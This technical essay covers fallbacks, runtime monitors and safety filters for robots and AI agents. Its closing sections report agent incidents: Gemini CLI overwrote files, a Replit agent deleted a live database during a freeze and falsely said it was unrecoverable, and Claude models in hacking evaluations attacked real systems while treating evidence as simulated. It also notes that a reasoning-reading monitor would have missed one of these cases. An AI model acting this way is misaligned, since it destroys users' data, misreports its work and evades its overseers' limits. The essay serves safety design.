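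The minimum is therefore 13%, so a robot with 14% should open the doors. If it ran the test instead, it would escape from methane but not from smoke. The recursion rules out the test even if methane is nine times as likely as smoke, because a plan must succeed under every possible fault. If the fallback for smoke used 6% instead of 9%, the test would need only 12% and would be the better route.

A plan can also combine finding out with making the answer matter less. Suppose the readings might instead come from dust after a roof fall that has blocked the main shaft. The robot would then have to leave by a side tunnel, which takes 9%, but methane or smoke would make that tunnel impassable. Looking with the camera takes 1% and shows whether the shaft is blocked. The robot needs 10% in total if the shaft is blocked, and 1 + 13 = 14%, exactly what it has, if the shaft is clear. It should look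 first, then open the doors if the shaft is clear. Running the chromatograph first would take 15%, which is more than it has.

### How a shared fallback reduces the evidence required

Real tests are noisy, and a system may need many readings to tell two faults apart. For each pair of faults, Guo and Wang prove that the expected evidence must be at least

kl(1 − δ − g, δ) when g < 1 − 2δ, and 0 otherwise,

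where kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). The evidence from a reading is its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently the two faults distribute that reading. The quantity g is the probability, when the first fault is the true one, that the system stops in a state where one fallback works for both.

A sensor that points to the correct fault 60% of the time provides about 0.081 units of evidence per reading. With a failure limit of 10%, a system that can never reach a shared fallback needs at least 22 readings on average. If it can reach the fallback in half of cases, the minimum falls to about four. At 80% the minimum is zero, because guessing in the remaining 20% of cases is wrong half the time, which gives a failure rate of exactly 10%.

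Homogenizing reduces how often the system needs readings, but does not make each reading more informative. Guo and Wang stress that the bound is necessary but not sufficient, so 22 readings might still be too few.

### Two simulated recovery tasks

For noisy problems, Guo and Wang replace the exact recursion with a planner that searches a limited number of steps ahead. The planner estimates success and failure separately for every fault that the evidence has not ruled out, discards any plan that exceeds the failure limit for any of them, and picks the remaining plan with the best worst-case success. If no plan passes, it uses a fallback that it has already certified as acceptable for all the remaining faults. If it has no such fallback, it takes the least risky option available.

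The experiments used two simulated tasks with a failure limit of 0.10. In the first, a computing cluster has a hidden fault. The planner can spend processing time, retries and spare copies of services on tracing the cause, or on actions such as switching to a standby database, which works whichever service crashed. In the second, a robot crosses a grid with a hidden fault in its sensors, motors, doors, position tracking or battery. It can run checks or take a corridor that stays usable under several faults. Each task had one version in which actions used predictable amounts of reserve and one with random losses of reserve.

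The planner stayed within the failure limit in all four settings. Its score measured success under the worst fault, summarized over a range of starting reserves. The planner outscored the best rival that also met the limit by 0.007 to 0.35, so its advantage was negligible in one setting.

Some competing methods had higher raw success but exceeded the failure limit. In the grid with random losses, a planner that combined success and failure into one objective had the highest raw success, 0.91, but its worst-case failure rate was 0.32. Two methods that concentrate on diagnosis had failure rates of 0.25 to 0.40 when losses were random, because they used up their reserve on tests. The ranking therefore depends on the limit, and someone willing to accept a 35% failure rate might prefer one of the competing methods.

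Removing the actions that create shared fallbacks cut the planner's score by 0.12 to 0.34. To check that the planner hadn't simply lost useful options, Guo and Wang replaced those actions with sham ones that had the same cost but left the faults needing different fallbacks. The score fell by the same amount. Removing the certified fallback raised the failure rate to between 0.36 and 0.63. Removing the check on the minimum reserve raised the score, but it also raised the failure rate above 0.25 when losses were random.

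The sham comparison is good evidence that shared fallbacks produced the gain in these tasks. But both tasks are highly abstract, and Guo and Wang built them to include actions that make different faults share a fallback. The results can't show how often a real robot or data centre has such an action. The planner also receives a list of possible faults and estimates of which fallbacks work for each. Getting these right may be the hardest part in practice.

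### Experiments with a guaranteed way back

A system that chooses to find out must stay safe while it gathers information. Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, extend the gatekeeper filter to let a robot learn about its own motion without giving up its safe plan. The backup is a cautious route to the goal, so the robot can fall back on it and still pursue the task.

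1. It computes a backup trajectory that is safe for every parameter value still possible and every disturbance within a known bound.
2. It generates informative detours of different lengths, each of which must rejoin the backup.
3. It surrounds each detour with a tube containing every path the robot might really follow, and discards the detour if the tube breaks a safety constraint.
4. It discards any detour that would take the mission over its cost budget.
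5. It follows the detour with the best score, which rewards a large predicted drop in uncertainty and penalizes length. If none is left, the robot stays on the backup.

To check a detour against the budget, the planner adds the cost so far, the cost of finishing on the backup and the detour's extra cost. For example, suppose the backup costs 100 for a whole mission and the budget is 110. If the robot has used 20 and finishing on the backup would cost 80, a detour that adds 8 fits the budget, with a total of 108, but one that adds 12 exceeds it, with a total of 112. What the robot learns on a detour may allow a less cautious backup with a lower cost, which leaves more of the budget for later experiments.

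The method is recursively feasible because every accepted detour rejoins a safe backup. Naveed and colleagues also prove that the mission stays within budget, assuming that narrowing the range of possible parameters never makes the backup use more of that budget.

In one simulation, a quadrotor had an unknown drag coefficient. A six-second detour helped narrow the coefficient's possible range by 88%, and the mission's total cost was 82.5% of the cost of following the original backup throughout. In a second simulation with two unknown coefficients, the ranges shrank by 34% and 89%, and the cost was 81.3% of the backup's. The first range shrank less because the quadrotor was in a narrow corridor, where the safety check rejected many of the detours.

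These are two individual simulations. The comparison planner never updated its model, so a planner that learned only from ordinary flight data might have made some of the same savings. The guarantee assumes that the robot observes its own state perfectly, so it covers an uncertain drag coefficient but not a faulty position sensor. The score rewards any reduction in uncertainty, even about things that don't affect the next decision. Naveed and colleagues leave the link between learning and lower cost to future work.

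### Deciding how to spend the reserve

A practical rule is to consider fallbacks before tests. If one fallback works from the current state for every remaining possibility, investigating isn't necessary for safety, though it may be for the task. Otherwise, the designer compares the worst cases of two options. One is to run the test and then use whichever possible fallback needs the most reserve. The other is to take a homogenizing action, which makes one shared fallback work for every possibility, and then use that fallback. The designer rules out any option that needs more than the available reserve. If both fit, testing is usually better when a specific answer would preserve much of the task, and homogenizing is usually better when the test is slow or unreliable.

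The system should repeat the comparison as the reserve shrinks, and set a reserve level at which it starts the shared fallback whatever the comparison shows. The crew of United Airlines Flight 173 had no such level in December 1978. Near Portland, Oregon, they heard an unusual thump as the landing gear went down and could not confirm that the gear had locked. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61* gives the remaining fuel as about 13,300 pounds and consumption as about 220 pounds a minute, enough for about an hour. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1979), the crew took only the first 23 minutes to do everything they could to make sure the gear was down.

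After that the crew had little left to learn, and an emergency landing with the passengers prepared for the gear to collapse was a fallback that suited both possibilities. But preparing a fallback can exhaust a reserve just as testing can. Preparing the cabin used fuel too, and the captain set no time limit for it. The engines began to fail 54 minutes after the delay started, and the aircraft crashed about six miles from the airport, killing ten people.

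The rule misleads when the system is wrong about its reserves. A full battery may not help a robot that is short of time. In Guo and Wang's grid task, a planner that tracked only its scarcest resource scored 0.03 to 0.12 lower than one that tracked each resource separately, but in the computing task the two scored almost the same.

A planner can also mistake a prediction for a test result. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) describes a planner for simulated household tasks that avoids this. The planner may use a learned model's guesses to discard plans, but it commits to a plan only if facts it has observed, or can deduce from them, satisfy the plan's requirements. If a plan relies on five queries, each with a 1% chance of giving the wrong answer, the chance that those errors make the plan unworkable is at most 5%.

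The most serious weakness is that the shared fallback also depends on the world model. In a real mine, opening the ventilation doors could feed a fire with fresh air, and diluting a dense pocket of methane could make it explosive. A fallback that works for every fault on the list may also fail for one the designer left out, and a test that only distinguishes the listed faults will not reveal the omission.

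## Detecting in time that the world model is wrong

Comparing tests and fallbacks for a list of possible faults assumes that the true fault is on the list. To detect a fault that isn't, a system needs a *monitor*, a component that checks at run time whether the estimate or the world model is still reliable. Its alarm helps only if it comes while the fallback can still succeed.

Suppose the camera of the car near the crest freezes on a picture of 15 m of clear road. If the monitor needs D seconds to notice, the car travels

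(D + 0.2)v + v²/10

metres between the freeze and standstill. With an immediate alarm, it can stop within the 15 m from 11.3 m/s. A delay of half a second lowers that speed to 9.2 m/s, and a delay of one second lowers it to 7.6 m/s. These figures assume that the car holds its speed until the alarm. A planner working from the frozen picture might accelerate instead, and half a second at 2 m/s² would bring the limit down to 8.3 m/s.

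The calculation of the recoverable set should therefore include detection delay. A state counts as recoverable only if the fallback still works after the longest delay the designer allows for, whatever the controller does in the meantime. Near the edge of the set there is hardly any time for detection, since at 11 m/s the car covers its 0.7 m margin in 0.06 s.

### Unfamiliar inputs and disagreeing models

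Many monitors for learned perception use an *anomaly score*, a number that tends to rise when an input differs from the training data. One way to get such a score is to train a network to compress and reconstruct familiar images. The network usually reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as the score.

The score measures how unfamiliar an input is, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of failure. An unusual billboard may raise the score without affecting the car's estimate of its position, while a lane marking painted in the wrong place may mislead the car but look too ordinary to raise the score. A designer has to measure separately how closely unfamiliarity correlates with error.

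Another common signal is disagreement within an *ensemble*, a group of models trained on the same data from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to be similar where there was plenty of training data and to differ where there was little. But the models can also make the same mistake. If all the training data came from dry roads, they may all predict the same short stopping distance on ice.

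In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) produced this failure in a simulated car. They trained its world model on 1,500 trajectories, then added a slippery zone that made the car move 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's disagreement was about the same inside the zone as outside, and it stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

Ensemble disagreement can also be low when a long prediction is wrong. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied a widely used type of world model on four simulated movement tasks, where it predicted up to 50 steps ahead without new images. When a prediction started from an unfamiliar state, later steps tended to drift back towards familiar ones. The five models in the ensemble then gave similar predictions again, even though the prediction was still far from the true outcome. Disagreement indicated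 the error of a single step reasonably well but was a poor guide to the accumulated error. Berger and colleagues present the drift itself as an observation rather than a definitive finding because they identified it largely by plotting the predicted paths.

Hansen and Wang (2026) report more encouraging results in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on video from 200 simulated tasks and tested three warning signals: how much a predicted state changes when the model turns it into an image and back, how unsettled the prediction is while the model computes it, and how much it varies with the random seed. All three rose with prediction error across about 9,000 held-out sequences. Errors were concentrated in situations with little training data.

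These findings are compatible. Hansen and Wang's sequences came from tasks the model had trained on, where a shortage of data was the main source of error. In the slippery zone, the images looked familiar but the physics had changed, so signals that detect a shortage of data had little to detect.

### Calibrating the alarm on recorded faults

A designer can turn an imperfect score into an alarm with a known miss rate. Sinha and colleagues do this with conformal prediction, which ranks a new value among recorded ones. The same method gave the error bounds for whole runs. Their planner tolerates estimation errors inside a set E, and a *fault* is any error outside it. The procedure has four steps.

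1. The designer records test runs in which the true state is known.
2. In each run, the designer finds the first fault and notes the anomaly score at that step. Runs without a fault contribute nothing. The noted scores form a set A, so |A| is the number of recorded faults.
3. In operation, the monitor ranks each new score a among those in A by computing

   q = (number of scores in A above a + U + 1) / (|A| + 1),

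   where U is a random whole number between 0 and the number of scores in A that equal a, which breaks ties.
4. The monitor raises an alarm if q ≤ 1 − δ, where δ is the chosen risk.

Suppose there are 19 recorded faults and δ is 0.1. The monitor then stays silent only if at least 18 of the 19 recorded scores are higher than the current one. If the next fault arises in the same way as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It has a 10% chance of falling in the lowest two places, where the monitor would miss the fault.

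For other numbers of faults, rounding can add a little. The general bound is

miss rate ≤ δ + 1/(|A| + 1) + TV.

The miss rate is the probability that no alarm has sounded by the first fault, given that a fault occurs. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the distribution of conditions at the first fault differs between the test runs and actual use. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

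Using only the first fault in each run makes the run count as one sample, as in the error bounds for whole runs. Otherwise, a hundred bad images from one rainstorm would be counted as a hundred independent examples. The planner needs the alarm by the first fault anyway.

To keep δ + 1/(|A| + 1) at 10%, the method needs more than 9 recorded faults, and to keep it at 1%, more than 99. With fewer, the monitor has to sound the alarm at every step. Collecting 100 faults takes about 300 test runs if a third of them contain a fault, and about 100,000 if one in a thousand does. A designer can cause faults deliberately, for instance by spraying water on a lens, but the calibration then covers that kind of fault and may not cover others.

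The bound holds however poor the score is, but a poor score causes many false alarms. If the score were unrelated to errors, a monitor with a 10% miss rate would have to sound the alarm on about 90% of its checks.

The TV term is the weakest part of the guarantee. It is zero if the environments stay the same and the designer collects the test runs with the planner that will be deployed, triggering the fallback whenever the true error leaves E. Otherwise it can be as large as 1, and Sinha and colleagues note that nobody can bound it tightly without further assumptions. A term of 0.3, for example, would raise a 10% bound to 40%.

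### The taxiing experiment

Sinha and colleagues tested the alarm on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway at about 5 m/s. A neural network trained on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings, used camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. They counted a heading error above 7 degrees or a position error above 1.3 m as a fault. The aircraft had to stay within 6 m of the centre line. The fallback was to brake to a stop, which needs no camera.

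Darkness, rain, snow, motion blur or image noise made about a third of the runs difficult after 13 to 19 seconds. The researchers used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing. The miss rate stayed within the bound at every setting they tried, and false alarms were close to zero even with the bound at 5%. With the bound at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs that ended in an emergency stop, the aircraft would have left the runway if it had carried on.

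This is good evidence that the calibration works when its assumptions hold. The test weather came from the same distribution as the calibration weather, so the TV term was zero by design. The experiment does not show how the monitor would perform in a kind of weather missing from the 100 calibration runs. With roughly 33 faults to calibrate on, the method also could not have produced a bound much below 3%.

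### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

For many tasks nobody can write the equations of motion by hand, such as pulling a block out of a tower. Engineers instead train a world model on recorded images and actions. It compresses each image into a *latent state*, a list of numbers, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A *latent safety filter* applies the reachability calculation to these latent states. A classifier l(z), trained on labelled examples, is negative when latent state z is a failure. The filter learns a value function that satisfies

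V(z) = min { l(z), max over a of V(z′) },

where z′ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action a. If V is negative, the model predicts a failure whatever the robot does.

Errors in the world model become errors in V because z′ is only a prediction. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows a simulated car driving into a region absent from the world model's training images. The model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place, so a filter based on that prediction would allow the action.

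Their method, UNISafe, adds unfamiliar predictions to the failure set. It measures the disagreement u within an ensemble, leaving out randomness that the individual models already expect, and replaces l(z) with

min { l(z), κ(ε − u) },

where ε is a threshold and κ a positive scaling factor. The result is negative for a known failure and also when disagreement exceeds ε. Since the value function looks ahead, the filter can turn the robot away before it reaches an unfamiliar situation. This partly solves the problem of late alarms, as long as the models disagree early enough.

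The threshold comes only from familiar runs, because nobody has examples of every unfamiliar one. The calibration therefore limits false alarms on familiar data but doesn't limit missed dangers. The method for the taxiing aircraft limits missed dangers instead, but it needs recorded faults.

In a test with a simulated car, UNISafe correctly identified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones, even though its training data never included the failure region. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states it identified to 43%, so detection depends heavily on how the threshold is calibrated. Another test used a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Each filter ran from 1,000 random starting positions.

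| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe without separating out expected randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the filter for known failures, but its failure rate was still high at 20%, and it overrode the robot's policy about 38% of the time instead of 7%. In Jenga tests on a real robot arm, the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, and it fell less often with UNISafe than with the filter for known failures. They caution that a prediction can be familiar and still wrong, and they assume that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions appear while the robot works.

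### Checking predictions against new images

After each action, Cao and Bansal's filter compares the latent state the model predicted with the one it infers from the new image. The filter uses recent gaps between the two to set a radius around the next prediction, then judges the proposed action by the lowest value of V within that radius. If the model has been accurate, the radius is small and the filter rarely interferes.

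The radius adapts through a number α_t, with a smaller α_t giving a larger radius:

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. With the researchers' settings of α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each such error lowers α_t by 0.04, and each step without one raises it by 0.01. If the filter did not cap the radius, errors would exceed the radius in about a fifth of steps over a long run. This guarantees how often the radius covers the model's error, but does not give the probability of staying safe.

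The prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery zone, and the filter steered the car clear of the obstacle. In another test, a real robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The researchers replayed throws that had missed, feeding the world model images that were ten frames (about two-thirds of a second) old. The filter prevented twice as many misses as the best competing filter. In the replay that the researchers show in detail, UNISafe's disagreement score barely changed, probably because an old image still looks normal.

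The method becomes cautious only after an error appears, so it works only if the car enters the slippery zone some distance before the obstacle. If the first visible error is the accident itself, comparing predictions with images reveals the problem too late.

### When the learned state leaves something out

That can happen when the latent state lacks a variable that matters for safety. For example, a model trained on ordinary camera images may never represent temperature, whereas an engineer writing a model by hand can list temperature as unknown and track its uncertainty. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested two versions of the problem on a real robot arm.

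In one experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. With a filter trained on both ordinary and infrared images, the arm lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With a filter trained on ordinary images alone, it failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20.

In the other, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera can show a spill after it happens, but not whether the bottle is full beforehand. The camera-only model assigned a spill probability below 20% to more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. A model that also used touch sensing made that mistake only once in 50 trials.

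A designer can look for such gaps before deployment by measuring what share of the uncertainty about safety an observation removes. In the wax task, ordinary images removed 22% of it and infrared removed 80%. Plain accuracy hid most of the difference. A simple classifier using ordinary images was right 87% of the time, mainly because safe states were much more common. When safe and unsafe states counted equally, its accuracy was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. This check would not have revealed the problem with the bottle, since ordinary images show a spill very well. To find that problem, the designer has to test how well the model predicts failures several steps ahead.

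For the wax, the researchers trained a model to reconstruct infrared images from ordinary ones. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera at run time. The model had learned that lifting the pan helps, but it could not determine the wax's temperature, so the filter lifted the pan earlier than necessary and at more variable temperatures.

For the rice, the alarm threshold was calibrated on 50 recorded spills, aiming to miss about 12% of spills. The camera-only filter had to block any action with a predicted spill probability above 2%, while the filter with touch sensing could allow up to 24%. Calibration made up for the missing sensor, in that both filters let 14% of the full bottles spill, but it did so by making the camera-only filter block many more safe actions. That filter allowed pouring from an empty bottle, which was harmless, in 18% of trials, compared with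 60% for the filter with touch sensing.

### How many safe actions the filters refuse

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) divide recorded latent states and actions into *cells* of similar cases and measure the *overlap*, the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell can refuse the unsafe actions in a cell only by refusing the safe ones too, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe actions it can refuse while accepting no recorded unsafe action. Practical filters use a classifier that can make finer distinctions, so they may refuse fewer safe actions.

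The test simulated a ball rolling through a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. The block appeared in the camera images but not in the ball's own position and speed readings. The researchers compared three designs, each calibrated to accept 2% of unsafe actions.

| Design | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted, block cases only | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier using the planner's latent state | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
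| World model also trained on safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The planner also reached 72% of goals without any filter, but it hit a wall in 37% of episodes and the block in 11%. With the separate encoder, these collision rates fell to 6% and 1%. The planner's latent state contained almost no information about the block. When the researchers moved only the block, so that the same action became safe or unsafe, the filter using that state never distinguished the two scenes.

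All three filters met the 2% target on average, but two accepted more than 10% of the unsafe actions that the block caused. The average could hide a similar weakness in the taxiing aircraft's monitor if, for example, most of the recorded faults came from rain.

A stricter target makes refusals much more common. At a target of 0.2%, the classifier using the planner's state refused 67% of safe actions, and the one with the separate encoder refused 28%. Missing information explains only some of the refusals, because a classifier given the exact positions of the ball and block still refused 26% of safe actions at the 2% target.

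These results come from one maze and one world model. The calibration used random actions, so its guarantee does not strictly cover the actions a planner proposes. A separate encoder can recover only what the images contain, so it would not help with the temperature of the wax.

### Errors that matter to the plan

A monitor can avoid some unnecessary alarms by ignoring errors that do not affect safety. A car can usually drive on if it fails to detect a parked van behind it, but missing the same van in front could be fatal. *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) presents SPARQ, a neural network that rates a proposed plan, taking into account perception failures the planner may have overlooked. If the rating is too low, the car switches to a fallback.

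In simulated driving, SPARQ made a planner five times safer and reduced its performance by 10%. On recordings of real traffic in Las Vegas, the network improved safety by 10% although it had trained only in simulation. The tests differ, so the gap between the two safety figures does not measure how much of the benefit was lost outside simulation, but it suggests that a designer should not count on a fivefold gain on real roads.

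*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, likewise recommends judging a monitor by its effect on the whole system, including how much it stops the system from working. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses three measures: the safety gained, the hazard that remains and the availability lost. The third is needed because a monitor that always stopped the robot would score perfectly on the first two. These measures can be loosely applied to the block-pulling task, where UNISafe lowered failures by 21 percentage points, left a failure rate of 20%, and raised the share of unfinished runs by 7 points.

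### False alarms and confirmation

A monitor that checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in a thousand checks gives one every 100 seconds on average. Requiring three alarms in a row would almost eliminate false alarms if they were independent, but often they aren't. Low sun, for example, can dazzle a camera for many seconds. Waiting for two more checks also takes 0.2 s, in which a car at 11 m/s travels 2.2 m, three times the distance it had to spare. The guarantee for the taxiing aircraft would also no longer hold unless the planner allowed for this delay.

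A system can sometimes start its fallback at the first alarm and check whether the alarm was right afterwards. If a car brakes at 5 m/s² for 0.2 s and the next two checks are clear, it has slowed by only 1 m/s. This suits fallbacks whose first step causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, but not one that cuts a drone's motors and opens a parachute.

### Repeated switching and when to resume

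A monitor that hands back control as soon as its score improves may have to intervene again immediately. Cao and Bansal saw this with UNISafe in a simulation where a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. After they altered the world model's timing or delayed its images, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate of the methods they compared, but its disagreement score kept crossing the threshold and the arm often stalled. With their own filter, the arm drew back from the vase, the value function rose, and the task policy resumed control. More runs still went unfinished than before they altered the timing or delayed the images, partly because the task policy had never trained to continue from the positions where the filter left the arm.

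One remedy is to use separate thresholds for starting and ending an intervention. The car might brake when it has less than 0.5 m to spare and resume normal driving only when it has at least 3 m. This reduces switching when the system is near the edge of the recoverable set and its estimate is accurate.

If the alarm means that the estimate is unreliable, a better prediction score is weak evidence that the fault has gone. A stationary car may predict its next camera image accurately because hardly anything changes, even if its model of the brakes is still wrong. Before resuming, the system needs a check that could reveal the original fault, such as comparing the camera with a different kind of sensor or braking gently at low speed. It also needs a new fallback computed from the fresh estimate, because the old one started from a state the system has since left.

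Sinha and colleagues avoid these questions because their controller never returns to the task. A fault after a restart may differ from the recorded first faults, for example because water is still in the camera housing. A designer who wants to allow restarts could include them in the calibration runs. Even then, each restart adds another chance of missing a fault, so the system should limit the number of restarts and, after the last one allowed, stay in its recovery set the next time it enters it until someone has inspected the system.

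## Applying the same steps to software agents

The fallbacks described so far end in a physical place, such as a roadside or a landing area. An AI agent that edits files, runs commands or books flights has no such place to go, but the method still works if its terms are read differently:

- The sensors are tool outputs, such as error messages, file listings and the results of database queries.
- The estimate is the agent's account of the system, including which folders exist, which database it is connected to and what it may change.
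- The world model is whatever the agent's language model has learned about the effects of commands.
- The failure set includes data lost with no copy left and payments nobody can reclaim.
- The recovery set contains the states from which someone can restore everything of value, even if the agent does nothing more.

Stopping is usually safer for a software agent than for a car, because a computer that receives no commands rarely does any damage. The main exception is half-finished work. If an agent stops after booking two of the three flights a group needs, its user is left with tickets nobody will use.

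### Three classes of action

An action is *reversible* if a later action can restore the exact earlier state. It is *compensable* if a later action can offset its effect without erasing it, and *irreversible* if neither is possible.

| Action | Usual class | What can change the class |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming a file | Reversible | Another file already has the new name, and the command overwrites it |
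| Deleting a file | Irreversible | A backup exists |
| Booking a flight | Compensable | The cancellation period has ended |
| Sending an email | Irreversible | The mail system still holds the message and can cancel it |

How reversible a command is depends on the state of the system as well as on the command. An agent with a wrong estimate of that state can therefore misjudge whether it will be able to undo what it is about to do.

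### Snapshots, transactions, staged deletion and dry runs

Before an agent starts work, designers can make more of its actions reversible, for example by setting up *snapshots*, which are stored copies of a disk or database at one moment. Like opening the ventilation doors in the mine, taking a snapshot provides a single fallback for many different mistakes. Restoring a snapshot erases any changes made after it, so with hourly snapshots, recovering from a mistake can erase up to an hour of work.

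A *transaction* groups several database changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. Until the agent commits the transaction, it can cancel the whole group. This suits short jobs, but Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, note that long transactions can slow a busy system severely or force other transactions to roll back too.

*Staged deletion* moves data to a holding area and erases it only after a waiting period. That period must be longer than the time people need to notice a mistake and restore the data. For example, 30 days is too short for a file that people open only to prepare quarterly reports.

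A *dry run* lists what a command would do without doing it. This can expose a wrong estimate before anything has changed, but it does not provide a way to undo the real run. The list can go out of date if another program changes the files before the real run.

In *Remediation*, an essay on agents that damage data, Vanlightly also recommends logging every operation before applying it and keeping secure, read-only backups. If the agent can delete the backups with the same password it uses for the data, one mistake can destroy both, much as a single fault on the F-16 in South Korea disabled both a primary system and its backup.

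### A folder that did not exist

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, tried Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent that works through typed commands. He asked it to rename a folder and move the contents into a new subfolder. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) summarizes Gupta's analysis of what happened next. The command to create the new folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist renames the file instead. Each file took the same new name and overwrote the one before, leaving only the last.

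The agent wrongly believed that the folder existed. On this account, the first move did no damage because it only renamed one file, but the second move destroyed that file. The agent would have saved every file by checking the destination before the second move, or by copying the files and deleting the originals only after checking the copies.

According to Vanlightly, the agent did make one check. It listed the original folder, found it empty and reported that this stage was complete. But the folder would have been empty whether the files had arrived safely or overwritten one another, so the check could not reveal the mistake.

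When Gupta asked the agent to undo the move, it looked for the files in the folder that had never existed. Its fallback, like the Cruise car's, relied on the same incorrect world model as its plan. This account is Gupta's, but the AI Incident Database entry *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* links to a purported record of the full session.

### A database that could be restored after all

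The same month, Jason Lemkin, founder of a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) quotes a later post in which Lemkin said the rollback had worked.

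It is unclear what state the agent took the database to be in when it deleted the data. The agent later attributed the deletion to panic after some queries returned nothing, but an agent's explanation of its own past actions is weak evidence. Its second mistake, reporting that the data was unrecoverable when it could be recovered, is better documented. Such a false report can also do harm, because a user who believes it may start again from nothing and let the stored copy expire.

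The rollback worked because it did not depend on the agent's account. Vanlightly argues that recovery may need to happen outside the agent, since whatever confused the agent can also spoil its attempt at repair. The freeze was only an instruction, so it depended on the agent following it, and Lemkin reported that the agent soon violated a freeze again. Giving the agent read-only access to the live database would have enforced the freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company was automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving rollback and building a planning-only mode for the agent.

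Newer models still make mistakes of this kind. Willison (2026) quotes a July 2026 statement by Thibault Sottiaux, who works on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, about a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the model was trying to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake. The users had given it full access and ran it without a *sandbox*, a barrier that limits which files a program can touch. A sandbox that excluded the home folder would have protected those files even if the model made the same mistake.

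### Models told that they were in a simulation

In 2026 Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during four tests of their hacking abilities. The company had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test machines connected. Anthropic's September assessment describes a different mistake in each incident.

| Model | Mistaken assumption | Effect on real systems |
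|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was simulated | Malicious code ran on 15 outside systems |
| Internal research model | It was in a replica of the internet, and nearby machines belonged to the exercise | It broke into unrelated systems and downloaded files |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company that it recognized as real was part of the exercise | It downloaded user data and probably deleted a user's record |
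| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Another organization's machine was part of the exercise | It changed settings and read one person's private information |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but further tests changed the company's view. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from its incident one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly reached that judgement in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concludes that the model interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. Unlike a car's sensor readings, an agent's estimate can shift towards whatever lets the task continue.

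Better evidence did not reliably change what Mythos 5 did, either. Anthropic replayed the moment when the model committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45%, roughly the same rate as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live stopped it from pursuing the original route.

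An agent that might be in either a simulation or the real world should take only actions that would be acceptable in both. Like any hard constraint, this rule applies whatever probability the agent assigns to each. In one replay, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered it to 1–2% or less when asked why it was continuing.

The tests also suggest that written instructions make a poor safety filter. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays if it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed this incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. The planner and the monitor would again have relied on the same wrong estimate. Anthropic reports that its newer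 monitors, which block actions as they happen, catch such behaviour reliably.

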